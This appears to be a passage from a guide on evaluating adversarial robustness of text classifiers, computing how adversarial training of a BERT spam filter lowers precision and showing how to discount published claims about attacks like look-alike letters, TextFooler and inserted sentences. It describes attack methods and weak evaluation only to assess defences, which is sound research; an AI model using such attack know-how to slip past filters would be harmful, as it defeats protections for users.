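Adversarial training can make a filter flag more legitimate messages, and a small rise matters when most messages are legitimate. The relevant measure is precision, the share of flagged messages that really are spam. If π is the share of all messages that are spam, then

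$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{detection rate}\times\pi}{\text{detection rate}\times\pi + \text{false alarm rate}\times(1-\pi)}$$

*Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* reports that BERT, after training on all nine attacks, caught 98.66% of ordinary spam and flagged 0.82% of legitimate messages. If 500 of 10,000 messages are spam, or 5%, the filter catches 0.9866 × 500, or about 493, spam messages and flags 0.0082 × 9,500, or about 78, legitimate ones. Precision is 493 / (493 + 78), or about 86%, so about one flagged message in seven is a false alarm.

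Before adversarial training, the same BERT caught 98.94% of spam and flagged 0.30% of legitimate messages. Putting those rates into the formula shows what the training cost:

| Share of messages that are spam | Precision before adversarial training | Precision after |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.7% | 99.2% |
| 20% | 98.8% | 96.8% |
| 10% | 97.3% | 93.0% |
| 5% | 94.6% | 86.4% |

The drawback is almost unnoticeable in a test set that is half spam, but when spam makes up 5% of messages, false alarms rise from about 28 to 78 per 10,000 messages. According to the study, spam made up 13.4% of an older collection of messages and may make up as much as 35% worldwide, so 5% is a demanding case for text messages. In other settings, attacks may be much rarer than 5%.

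The estimate is also imprecise. The test set had 5,000 legitimate messages, so the 0.82% false alarm rate is 41 messages, and chance alone could easily change that count by a dozen. If 5% of messages are spam, precision could plausibly be anywhere from 83% to 90%. The study's group of three classifiers had a false alarm rate of 2.94%, so its precision at that spam rate could not exceed 64%, even if it caught every spam message.

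### Reading a published claim

Few papers take all six steps, but a reader can usually work out which ones are missing and how far to discount the result.

*Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* reports that its fully trained filter catches 99.5% of spam with look-alike letters, but that figure is much too high for most purposes. The training data included look-alike letters, and the filter caught 79.7% when the researchers left them out of training. They also tested on altered texts that they had generated earlier, so nobody searched for the retrained filter's own weaknesses. The 99.5% is a fair estimate of how much spam the filter would catch from a spammer who uses a familiar trick without first testing it on the filter.

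FreeLB++'s 51.5% under TextFooler in the benchmark by Li and colleagues is stronger evidence. Li and colleagues stated the limits, attacked each defended classifier separately, and did not train FreeLB++ on the attacks. They did not check for overconfidence, which could matter because PGD's gain in the experiments by Raina and colleagues was 2 points without overconfidence and 40 with it.

In *Antares-Smaug*, new inserted sentences succeeded 3.4% of the time. This figure is credible because the researchers held those sentences out and trained a control. But it is an average over single strings, so the best-of-34 result is more relevant to an attacker who can try again.

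Some papers don't report whether the researchers attacked the new classifier or only tested it on texts saved from an earlier attack. Si and colleagues had to email several research groups to find out. When this information is missing, a reader can't rule out that even a 40-point gain came only from a new random seed.
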